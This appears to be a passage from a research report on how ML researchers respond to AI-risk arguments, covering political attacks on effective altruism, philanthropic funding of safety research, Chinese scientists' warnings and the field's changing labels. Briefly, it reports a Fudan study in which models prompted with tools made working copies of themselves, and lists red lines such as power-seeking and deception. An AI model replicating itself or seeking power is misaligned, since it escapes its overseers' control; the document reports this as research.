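These attacks may have hurt EA's standing with officials, and with companies that depend on government contracts, more than the scandals did. Their effect on ML researchers is harder to guess. If identity-protective cognition shapes how researchers respond, those who dislike the administration might think better of a group that Hegseth insults and those who support it might think worse of that group, so opinions could move further apart while the average stayed the same.

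No survey seems to have asked ML researchers how they reacted to either man. But the attacks didn't make concern about AI disreputable, since most AI researchers in the November 2026 survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

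## Does philanthropic funding make academic work look less credible?

David Sacks's phrase "propaganda money" was a political attack, but ML researchers could have milder doubts about the funding. One couple's fortune pays for much of the research on a danger the couple already takes seriously, so a skeptical colleague might wonder whether that research would have reached the same conclusions with a different funder.

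### Who pays

US federal agencies have had little appetite for alignment research, so most organizations in the field rely on private donors, as Transformer explains. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list from mid-2026, gives these estimates of spending on AI safety:

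| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Jaan Tallinn's money | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
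| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other. Taken at face value, and with a few smaller funders included, they imply that Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the total in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on one couple. But the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its grants may raise a different suspicion.

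The $400 million is well above Transformer's figure of $205 million for the period since January 2024. The bulletin includes a second Coefficient Giving fund and covers all of 2025, which probably explains much of the gap.

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. An estimate for 2024, repeated by the reference site Longterm Wiki, was $28 million. Only part of this money reaches universities, and the totals don't show how much. Even if the 2024 estimate missed some grants, an ML professor is now much more likely to have a colleague who takes this money.

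### What a grant tells colleagues

A grant lets a professor hire students, and students do most of the work in an ML lab. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 over four years for David Krueger's research at Cambridge. That year it also chose four PhD students from 397 applicants for its AI fellowship, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*. A fellowship that accepts 1% of applicants looks good on a CV regardless of who funds it.

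Some universities regard the money as an honor. When Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, won an Open Philanthropy grant in 2025, the university's college of engineering published a notice headed "AI safety research attracts funding from Open Philanthropy", which the grant-search company Granted reproduces.

A less friendly colleague may suspect that the donor chose the conclusion. A donor can do this without corrupting anyone, simply by choosing whom to fund. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 of 100 qualified professors worry about existential risk, and that a donor funds half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80. The donor then supports 10 worried professors and 8 unworried ones, so 56% of the grantees are worried, compared with 20% of the profession. Nobody has changed their mind or fudged a result, and each paper may be sound, but an outsider who judged the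 profession's opinion by the grantees would greatly overestimate how many professors are worried.

### Peer review between donor and researcher

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American computer science, announced a program in which the donor had no role in choosing grantees. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for research on making ML systems safe and planned to spend $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, were partners. Open Philanthropy records a $5 million grant to the program, a quarter of the planned total.

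Researchers applied to NSF for up to $1.5 million per project. An NSF program officer sent each proposal to outside experts, usually three to ten, and NSF made the final decision. The donors could watch the process and read reviews with the reviewers' names removed. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

These rules stopped the donors from picking the winners, but the donors had helped set the program's aims. NSF's description of the problem includes systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the definition of goal misgeneralization. NSF also wrote that safety may require methods for reverse-engineering the internal logic of learned models, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Both topics were popular in the AI safety community. NSF excluded research on defending systems against adversaries,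 a popular subject among ML researchers outside that community.

The first $10.9 million went to 11 projects that would have surprised a critic of effective altruism, because even a reviewer who thought existential risk was nonsense could have recommended any of them. According to NSF, they included work on self-driving cars, household robots and power systems. Only a couple were mainly about generative AI, and one of those, at Harvard, was to study its safety in both the "near and long term". None of NSF's summaries mentions extinction.

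The program therefore gave safety research a respectable new messenger. NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the program sent "a clear message to the AI research community" that the agency considered safety paramount. But because NSF never asked researchers to accept a donor's view of extinction risk, the program is weak evidence about whether they would.

NSF has since archived the program. In 2026 it was planning another, AI Forge, with the defense research agency DARPA. According to Granted, the new program's subjects include interpretability, control and robustness. If AI Forge goes ahead, more academics will be able to study these subjects without naming a philanthropic funder on their papers, though some may be just as wary of naming a military one.

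### Doctors and drug companies

Medicine offers the best experiments on how a funder's name affects expert readers. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked American internists to read summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, for cholesterol, diabetes and angina. Of 503 doctors approached, 269 took part. The summaries came in 27 versions, one for each combination of drug, trial quality (high, medium or low) and stated funding (none mentioned, the National Institutes of Health or a large drug company). Each doctor read three, which together covered every level of quality and every kind of funding.

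The team measured the effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less willing to prescribe the drug:

| Comparison | Odds ratio for willingness to prescribe |
|---|---|
| High-quality trial instead of medium | 3.07 |
| Low-quality trial instead of medium | 0.64 |
| Company funding instead of no stated funder | 0.68 |
| Company funding instead of public funding | 0.52 |

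Naming a drug company as the funder reduced doctors' willingness to prescribe about as much as running a noticeably worse trial did. If half the doctors would prescribe a drug after a publicly funded trial, an odds ratio of 0.52 implies that only about 34% would do so after an identical company-funded one. The company's name also lowered doctors' confidence in the results (odds ratio 0.71) and their rating of the trial's rigor (0.63), even though they could read the methods for themselves. The effect was similar for good and bad trials. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) reported that this concerned Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder.

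The doctors may have been reasonable. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a reader can't see whether a company withheld data, hid an earlier failure or hired a ghostwriter. If companies do these things more often than public funders, a careful reader should trust company-funded trials a bit less, even when the summary looks flawless.

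The experiment had two weaknesses. The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), so some may have given the answers they thought a skeptical doctor should give. The company-funded versions also said that the lead author had financial ties to the company, so the funder's name wasn't the only difference.

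Two later trials, whose participants weren't told the purpose, found no clear effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of real company-funded trials. Naming the company changed their confidence by +0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a margin of error from −0.6 to +1.0. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary about an invented antipsychotic. They rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 on average with a company funder and 4.76 without one. Yet the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that, in general, a drug company can influence a study's results.

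These results don't necessarily contradict Kesselheim's. By the usual conversion, his odds ratio for confidence is about a fifth of a standard deviation, or 0.3 to 0.4 points on the Dutch scale. That is within the drop of up to 0.47 points that the Dutch trial could not rule out. The loss of confidence may be real but small, and larger when people know that someone is checking whether they notice the funder.

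### Would ML researchers react the same way?

Coefficient Giving doesn't make money if a professor's paper on deception in language models turns out to be right, whereas a drug company does if doctors believe its trial. In that respect, it looks more like a public funder than a drug company. But the paper might support Coefficient Giving's beliefs, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. It is hard to guess whether an ML researcher would see it as closer to the National Institutes of Health or to Pfizer.

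Doctors have also learned about hidden trial data from decades of scandals. Computer scientists seem less alert to funders' influence. When Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla showed colleagues an early draft of a paper on technology companies' funding of universities, the colleagues were defensive, couldn't see how funding might sway research, and thought peer review was enough protection (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020, *The Grey Hoodie Project*). People with that attitude may not find a philanthropist's grantees less credible either.

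ML reviewers often don't know who paid for the work they are judging, because authors normally leave acknowledgments out of an anonymous submission. Readers of the published paper can find the funder if they look. They can also rerun many ML experiments, which a doctor can't do with a drug trial. Neither reviewers nor readers can see the projects that a funder turned down.

A study could easily show ML researchers the same abstract with NSF, Coefficient Giving, Google or no funder listed. Reliably detecting an effect as large as the one on doctors' confidence would take about 440 readers per version, far more than any study of AI risk readings has had.

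### The critics' case

The community's critics worry more about a small group of donors' influence on the whole field than about individual papers. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and who share friends, colleagues and sometimes partners. The evaluation group METR, for instance, grew out of a nonprofit whose founder, Paul Christiano, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith, but the ties can still look like a conflict of interest to outsiders. Campos and Schiff argue in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that closeness to major donors helped the movement rise in the leading AI companies, and that its shared culture partly explains why critics call AI safety a "near-monoculture".

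Funding may also influence which topics researchers choose. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the rush into mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". His own center has received money from Open Philanthropy, so he isn't criticizing grantmakers purely as an outsider. By Longterm Wiki's estimate, 68% of Open Philanthropy's recorded technical safety grants in 2024, by value, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Graduate students choosing a thesis that year had good reason to take this into account. Still, evaluations also matter to companies and governments, so the topic would probably have grown without Open Philanthropy's funding.

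The criticism reached a much larger audience in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. As Lazzaro (2023) summarizes in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had such a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. A fourth senator's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now.

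A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such fellows, and Lazzaro also notes that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But the story made the fellows' funding look like part of a campaign. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published the same month, reported that most of the city's new AI think tanks had links to effective altruism, and that Open Philanthropy had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. An ML researcher who read either article could reasonably wonder whether a colleague's grant was part of the same campaign. Neither reporter found that the funder had told a scientist what to conclude.

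### The defenders' case

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published many of its grants, including small ones. It lists $100,000 for Samet Oymak, a professor studying how to control and supervise AI systems, and $19,200 for someone to spend four months teaching themselves machine learning. A covert influence campaign would be unlikely to publish such grants. But the disclosure isn't complete. *AI safety funder bulletin* counts only Coefficient Giving's public grants, and its compiler didn't know how much the funder had given to AI safety privately.

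The money has also gone to people who criticize the cause. David Thorstad wrote an early version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded. Krueger, whose lab Open Philanthropy supported, has bluntly criticized bad arguments on LessWrong. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published the long article on the field's insularity. These examples show that the funder tolerates dissent, but not how often it rejects dissenters. Open Philanthropy listed alignment topics in its PhD fellowship description but said it expected fellows to find very different ones. An applicant could believe that and still think it safer to propose a listed topic.

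Defenders can also ask whose money the rest of the field takes. Abdalla and Abdalla went through the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, looking for ties to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI:

| Tie to a large technology company | Among professors whose CVs settled the matter | If every unclear CV meant no | If every unclear CV meant yes |
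|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or award as a professor | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 73% |
| Any financial tie, including student funding and past jobs | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% | 91% |

Many professors don't list their funding, so the true shares could be anywhere between the last two columns. The broader measure counts even a summer internship from twenty years ago. These are also four of the richest departments in North America, so professors elsewhere may have fewer ties. Among professors with informative CVs who had published on AI ethics, 32 of 33 had some financial tie.

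This weakens any complaint that singles out philanthropy. The companies have an interest in reassuring findings, as Coefficient Giving arguably has in worrying ones, and company money reached far more of the field. Google itself has used the funding argument, questioning a nonprofit's critical research on the grounds that a rival, Oracle, had paid for it. But one conflict of interest doesn't cancel another, so a reader who takes the argument seriously should be a little more careful with papers funded by either source.

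### Has anyone refused or hidden the money?

No ML professor seems to have publicly refused an Open Philanthropy grant because of what colleagues would think, or to have been found hiding one. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the stigma is mild, because a professor who never applies leaves no record and has little reason to explain the decision.

Hiding the funding would also be difficult. NSF required everyone in its program to credit Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in their publications, and its public award records name the partnership, as a copy on GrantEngine shows.

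The clearest reluctance to accept philanthropic funding has come from outside universities. METR and the Alignment Research Center have reportedly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest, which matter more for groups that want to be seen as neutral testers. Other groups take money from several donors. Adam Gleave's research group announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A skeptic would find it harder to accuse such a group of sharing one donor's opinions, although two of those three funders became involved because they already feared advanced AI.

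## What role do senior Chinese scientists play in China?

Chinese AI safety researchers have no funder equivalent to Coefficient Giving. Nonprofits in China need government approval and mostly stick to conventional causes, so universities do most of the country's safety research. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and describes the visit in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The safety researchers he met were mostly professors on ordinary career paths, unlike the outsiders who started the field in the West. One professor who had published a lot on AI safety told him that colleagues didn't compare P(doom) estimates over lunch, and seemed surprised that Americans did.

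No survey appears to have asked Chinese ML researchers whether they have heard of effective altruism or LessWrong. If few have, as Labenz's account suggests, an author's ties to either can't do much harm there. Being foreign might hurt an author more. Someone told Labenz that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western plot to slow the country down. He met nobody who believed this, and nobody can check the story because he had promised not to name the people he spoke to. Anthropic also sponsored the episode. The same professor did tell him, though, that colleagues didn't really read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about a race to superintelligence, because it was "too political".

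The suspicion has some basis. The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and if every country slowed down equally, the leading American companies would keep their lead. When Dario Amodei proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" in September 2026, the technology analyst Lian Jye Su said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Researchers may care less about this rivalry than governments do. Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study of the AI safety community and speaks Mandarin, says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that people she asks in China often tell her an arms race doesn't shape the discussion there.

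The same warning should be more persuasive from a senior Chinese scientist, who has no obvious wish to see China fall behind, just as denials of the "death panel" rumor were more persuasive from Republicans. Foreign scientists can also be influential. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* says that a think tank inside China's industry ministry prominently cited Geoffrey Hinton in a report on its own safety tests.

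### Six scientists

Andrew Yao is the most decorated of the Chinese scientists who have warned about AI. He won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, left Princeton for Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004, and has taught many of China's leading computer scientists. His field isn't machine learning, so ML researchers could discount him, as some of their American colleagues discounted Stuart Russell. His clearest warnings are joint statements he has made with other scientists since October 2023.

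Ya-Qin Zhang ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, was later president of Baidu, and now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and has said that companies should reserve a minimum share of their resources for safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) reports that he and two other prominent figures suggested shares between 10% and 20%.

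Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, studies public policy, not computer science. He chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance, which stated in its June 2019 principles that AI should be safe and controllable. His influence comes mostly from his access to government, and ML researchers have little reason to defer to him on whether a neural network will resist correction.

Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed the extinction statement. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term.

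Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, briefed Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI in 2018. In November and December 2023 he wrote in two Communist Party newspapers that human-level AI could lead to the extinction of humanity, and called for work on controlling and aligning it. He had already published an article on the dangers of such AI in 2021, with Huang Tiejun, another government adviser, and other colleagues. They based their summary of possible solutions on *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom many Western researchers dismissed.

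Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University wrote one of the most widely used Chinese ML textbooks, so he perhaps has the best credentials of the six for an audience of ML researchers. In January 2018 he argued in the China Computer Federation's magazine that nobody should try to build "strong AI", meaning machines with minds and self-awareness. He reasoned that such machines would be more capable than people, would have no reason to keep serving them, and might threaten their survival.

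But Zhou Zhihua also wrote that mainstream AI research had never aimed at strong AI and that existing methods wouldn't lead to it automatically, so readers could agree with him without changing their work. He was warning about a different kind of machine from the ones companies now sell. His argument also depends on machines being conscious, while Russell's requires only that a machine be given a badly chosen objective.

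Rank matters in all scientific communities, but in China it often comes with a role in the state. Gao is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and an adviser to the government, and the party chose to publish his views in those articles. A researcher who took his warning seriously might have done so for any of these reasons, and might also have thought it unwise to disagree in public.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

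In October 2023 Yao and Zhang joined Bengio and Russell to start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that end in public statements. Zhang's institute at Tsinghua lists five meetings up to 2026:

| Meeting | Date | Main demand or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Governments and companies should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance |
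| Beijing | March 2024 | AI should not cross five "red lines": replicating or improving itself autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and deception |
| Venice | September 2024 | Developers should show their national authorities that their systems won't cross such lines |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Countries should cooperate against the danger of misaligned AI |
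| London | April 2026 | Countries should work together against AI-assisted cyberattacks and the misuse of biology |

*The State of AI Safety in China* describes the Chinese participants as a small but influential group. Signatories of the Beijing statement included Xue; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in a personal capacity. Hinton also signed. He and Yao took part in the Shanghai meeting, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

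The statements became more specific between 2023 and 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, also called for emergency planning, independent audits and research into ways of checking developers' claims. Participants at the London meeting warned of a less controversial risk, that groups with limited technical skill could have some of a nation-state's cyberattack abilities within a year. Someone who dismisses the idea of a machine taking over can still fear such attacks, so broad support for the London statement would be little evidence of belief in loss of control.

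The dialogues have some ties to the Western safety community. Adam Gleave's group FAR.AI, whose backers include Coefficient Giving, helped run the early meetings. Someone who looked could find the link, but no prominent Chinese researcher seems to have complained about it.

### The *Science* paper

Yao, Zhang and Xue were also among the 25 people who wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. Hinton and Bengio were the best-known Western co-authors. The paper warned that companies were racing to build systems that act on their own, that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe, and that people could irreversibly lose control of them. It called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

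Publication in *Science* is a far better credential than a forum post, and the list of authors made it hard to call the paper an American position. But the three Chinese authors don't count as three independent opinions, because Yao and Zhang had founded the dialogues with Bengio, and a draft of the paper appeared the same month as the first meeting.

An experiment in China could show readers the same extract from the paper under either Yao's name or Bengio's. It would need about 175 readers per name to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, or to have measured whether Chinese ML researchers read the paper.

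### What do Chinese ML researchers think?

Zeng himself carried out the most relevant survey. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports answers from 1,032 people between May and July 2021. About 29%, or roughly 300, were AI scholars or worked in AI development. Another group of 63 people, which may overlap with the first, had honors from China's main computing and AI societies or from a leading Beijing AI institute.

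| | All respondents | Respondents with honors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68% | 72% |
| People should develop strong AI | 77% | 79% |

Many respondents evidently held both views. The yes-or-no answers also don't measure how large they thought the risk was, since someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 90% could have answered yes. People in AI were somewhat less likely than others to see an existential risk. The 72% figure for honored experts has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it doesn't show that eminent people worried more than the rest.

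The team recruited people through public links and WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and invited the honored experts through their institutions. People interested in strong AI were probably more likely to answer. The survey came before ChatGPT and most of the scientists' public warnings, so it can't show whether those warnings influenced anyone. It does suggest that the idea of existential risk was not strange to Chinese AI researchers in 2021.

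Western surveys are even less help. In University College London's survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), about 300 of the 3,765 researchers who named a country (8%) worked in China. All of them had published in English and were willing to answer in English. The paper gives no separate results for them. If they resembled the whole sample, only about ten would have named existential risk as their greatest worry, too few for a useful comparison.

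Among the 352 respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey, those who had been undergraduates in Asia thought AI had an even chance of beating people at every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North American universities. Zeng and Sun thought their respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts did. The two studies recruited very different people and asked different questions, and neither result shows whether researchers trusted Yao.

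*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports a survey of 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, taken a month after the Beijing dialogue. 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and the students ranked AI last among several possible threats to humanity's existence. Yao, Zhang and Xue all work at Tsinghua, so the warnings had not made extinction from AI a leading worry even on their own campus. But 61% of the students thought safe AI required cooperation between China and the US, which suggests they did not see AI safety as a foreign trick. Most of the students were not ML researchers, and nobody had surveyed them before the warnings began.

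### Counting safety papers

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that promotes AI safety, keeps the best record of what Chinese researchers publish. It counted an average of six papers a month on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning large models and AI for scientific research, between April and October 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six months. Labenz reports that Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, about nine times the 2023 rate. For comparison, NeurIPS submissions roughly doubled over the same three years.

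In 2024 Concordia identified 11 important research groups, mostly in universities. To qualify, a group needed a researcher listed among the last two or three authors, where the person in charge usually appears, on at least three of these papers. In eight of the groups, such a researcher had also won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked among the most cited in their field. So the work had attracted established researchers. But the label "Chinese" is loose, because one group belonged to Microsoft and ByteDance's safety researchers were in the United States.

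These counts don't measure belief in existential risk. Concordia includes papers on watermarks, fake-image detection and tricks that make chatbots break their rules, but leaves out most safety work on smaller models. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models would have added to the total without changing their views on AI risk. Concordia also has an interest in showing that the field is growing, and it discloses that it has taken consulting fees from companies in China.

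Vocabulary is a more direct sign of influence. In October 2023 a team led by researchers at Peking University posted *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which organizes the field into robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It covers goal misgeneralization, power-seeking and deceptive alignment, ideas that began in or near the Western safety community. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, Chinese groups published three large surveys of alignment and evaluation around that time.

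Gao was the last author of the Peking University survey, so a senior scientist and younger researchers were working on the same subject. But its authors also included two members of Concordia and several people at Western institutions, so they picked up the vocabulary through direct contact. A review of a field can also describe a danger without its authors thinking it likely.

### What else could explain the growth?

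ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals are an obvious explanation for the jump in Concordia's count of papers. In the summer of 2023, Meta and several Chinese companies released capable language models that anyone could download, so university laboratories had models to test for weaknesses and fix. The dialogues don't explain the timing very well. The count jumped in the months after the Oxford meeting, but a paper that appeared in November must usually have been under way before the scientists met in October.

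Regulation gave companies a practical reason to pay for this research. Labenz says Chinese companies could not release models like ChatGPT for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards. To get permission, a company needed a chatbot that reliably avoided forbidden subjects. Methods that make a model refuse political questions can also make it refuse to help with weapons.

The government has also encouraged safety research more directly. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions launched a safety association as a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated as evidence that official talk about catastrophic risks was becoming more concrete. Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a national standards group and used its first meeting in March 2026 to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance",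 according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. That July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster as AI advances, so young researchers no longer need Yao's endorsement to study the subject.

The scientists may have helped persuade the government. Gao had briefed the leadership years earlier. If they did, state policy would be one way their warnings spread. But officials could have reached the same conclusion from foreign governments, from the models themselves, or because they had long wanted to keep technology under control.

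The topics researchers study help to separate these explanations. Content rules can account for research on refusals, but they don't require anyone to study whether a model can copy itself. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University posted *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open models tools and told them to make working copies of themselves. One model succeeded in half of its trials and the other in 90%. The dialogues had used the phrase "red line", and their list included unaided replication, so the idea seems to have spread from the signatories to working researchers. But it could also have come from American companies, which were already testing for the same ability.

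Labenz's best evidence points to foreign influence. At the opening of a safety center at Tsinghua in July 2026, Chinese researchers showed slides with the names and logos of Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research and the UK AI Security Institute, citing their earlier work as inspiration. Labenz recalls that Redwood Research appeared too. Several of these groups have close ties to the community that some American academics avoid. The researchers in Beijing seem to have judged the groups by their experiments, or at least not to have held those ties against them.

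### Skeptics and officials

Chinese skeptics have tended to argue that the risks from AI are not near. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that human-level AI might escape control, but called this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. Andrew Ng had made a similar argument when he compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The think tank's view may matter more to Chinese researchers than Ng's did to American ones, because bodies like it help write the standards that companies follow.

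The dialogues could also have succeeded with officials and foreigners while most ML researchers ignored them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton met Chinese officials privately during his 2025 visit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* recounts that a vice minister led a Chinese delegation of academics to the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. Yao, Zhang and Zeng appear in the long list of contributors to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. A handful of people who speak English and know ministers can do all of this without changing any laboratory's plans.

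Some meetings include a wider group. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which followed a scientific exchange in May 2026, lists Pan among its participants, along with researchers from Huawei and Zhejiang University. Governments have also begun to talk without the scientists' help. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for warning each other of dangerous incidents, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

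A chief executive's signature can change little about what a company does, as Zhipu shows. Its chief executive signed the red lines in March 2024, and two months later, at a summit in Seoul, the company joined others in promising to publish a plan for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that made the promise had kept it by October 2025. Labenz still found no such plans in July 2026. He guessed that companies and officials both saw setting standards as the government's job, so a company might seem presumptuous if it published its own. In September 2026 Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed among that month's safety news. But by then Zhipu's engineers had seen far more alarming models than anyone had in 2024, so the staged release may have had nothing to do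 with the signature.

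## Has changing the name or the label helped?

People who worry about advanced AI have renamed their subject several times in 25 years, and two well-known organizations that work on it changed their names in 2025. A better label might describe the work more accurately, or separate it from people whom ML researchers distrust. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of the changes made ML researchers more receptive. The record consists mainly of the reasons people gave for the changes and the misunderstandings that followed.

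### Five labels

| Label | Who used it early or made it popular | Intended meaning | What an ML researcher may think of instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky, around 2001 | AI designed from the start to have goals that are good for people | A robot with pleasant manners |
| AI alignment | Stuart Russell and MIRI, from about 2014 | Making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend | Training a chatbot to follow instructions |
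| AI safety | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | Preventing harm from badly designed AI | Fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI |
| ML safety | Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors, 2021 | ML research on long-term and rare dangers | The everyday reliability of ML systems |
| AI security | The British government, 2025 | Serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Protecting computers from hackers |

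Yudkowsky wrote "Friendly" with a capital F to show that he meant something technical. "Alignment" sounded less like a personality trait, and it had the support of a more eminent researcher, Russell, whose 2014 essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* called for AI that was "provably aligned with human values". MIRI named its research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and later changed "Superintelligence" in the title to "Machine Intelligence".

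MIRI had already changed its own name from the Singularity Institute in 2013, because it had just sold its annual conference to Singularity University and wanted to avoid being confused with the university. But the plainer names weren't enough to persuade Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who in 2016 still saw limited potential in MIRI's agenda.

"Alignment" became ambiguous as it became popular. In 2022 OpenAI described training a language model to follow instructions as aligning it, and a researcher can do that work without thinking about a machine that resists being switched off. Computational linguists had long used the word for matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay about talking to academics complained that safety writers often give new meanings to terms that academics already use.

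"AI safety" sounds like ordinary engineering, which makes the label appealing but also easy to misunderstand. Hobbhahn often met academics who took it to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI, though this was usually quick to clear up. Yudkowsky and others eventually began to write "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, which is much harder to misunderstand but would seem too informal in a grant application.

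The label "ML safety" presented the subject as part of the researchers' own field. Hendrycks and his three co-authors, who included Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, defined it as making ML more beneficial "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". "Long-tail" can equally suggest a catastrophe or an unusual input, such as a horse on a motorway in front of a self-driving car. All four had done respected ML research, so if their paper was well received, their reputations may have helped as much as the label.

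### What does "AI safety" cover?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that academics were right to keep using the term "AI safety" broadly. They define a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. This includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy as well as extinction. It excludes some other research on AI, such as whether governments may legitimately use it to make decisions, or how it could improve political representation.

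They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but don't apply it. Some restrict the field to catastrophes from future systems. The Wikipedia article on AI safety, for example, opens with accidents, misuse and other harms, then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, in which people identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and reduce them. That would exclude Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, and also proposals to license powerful models, because neither uses engineering methods.

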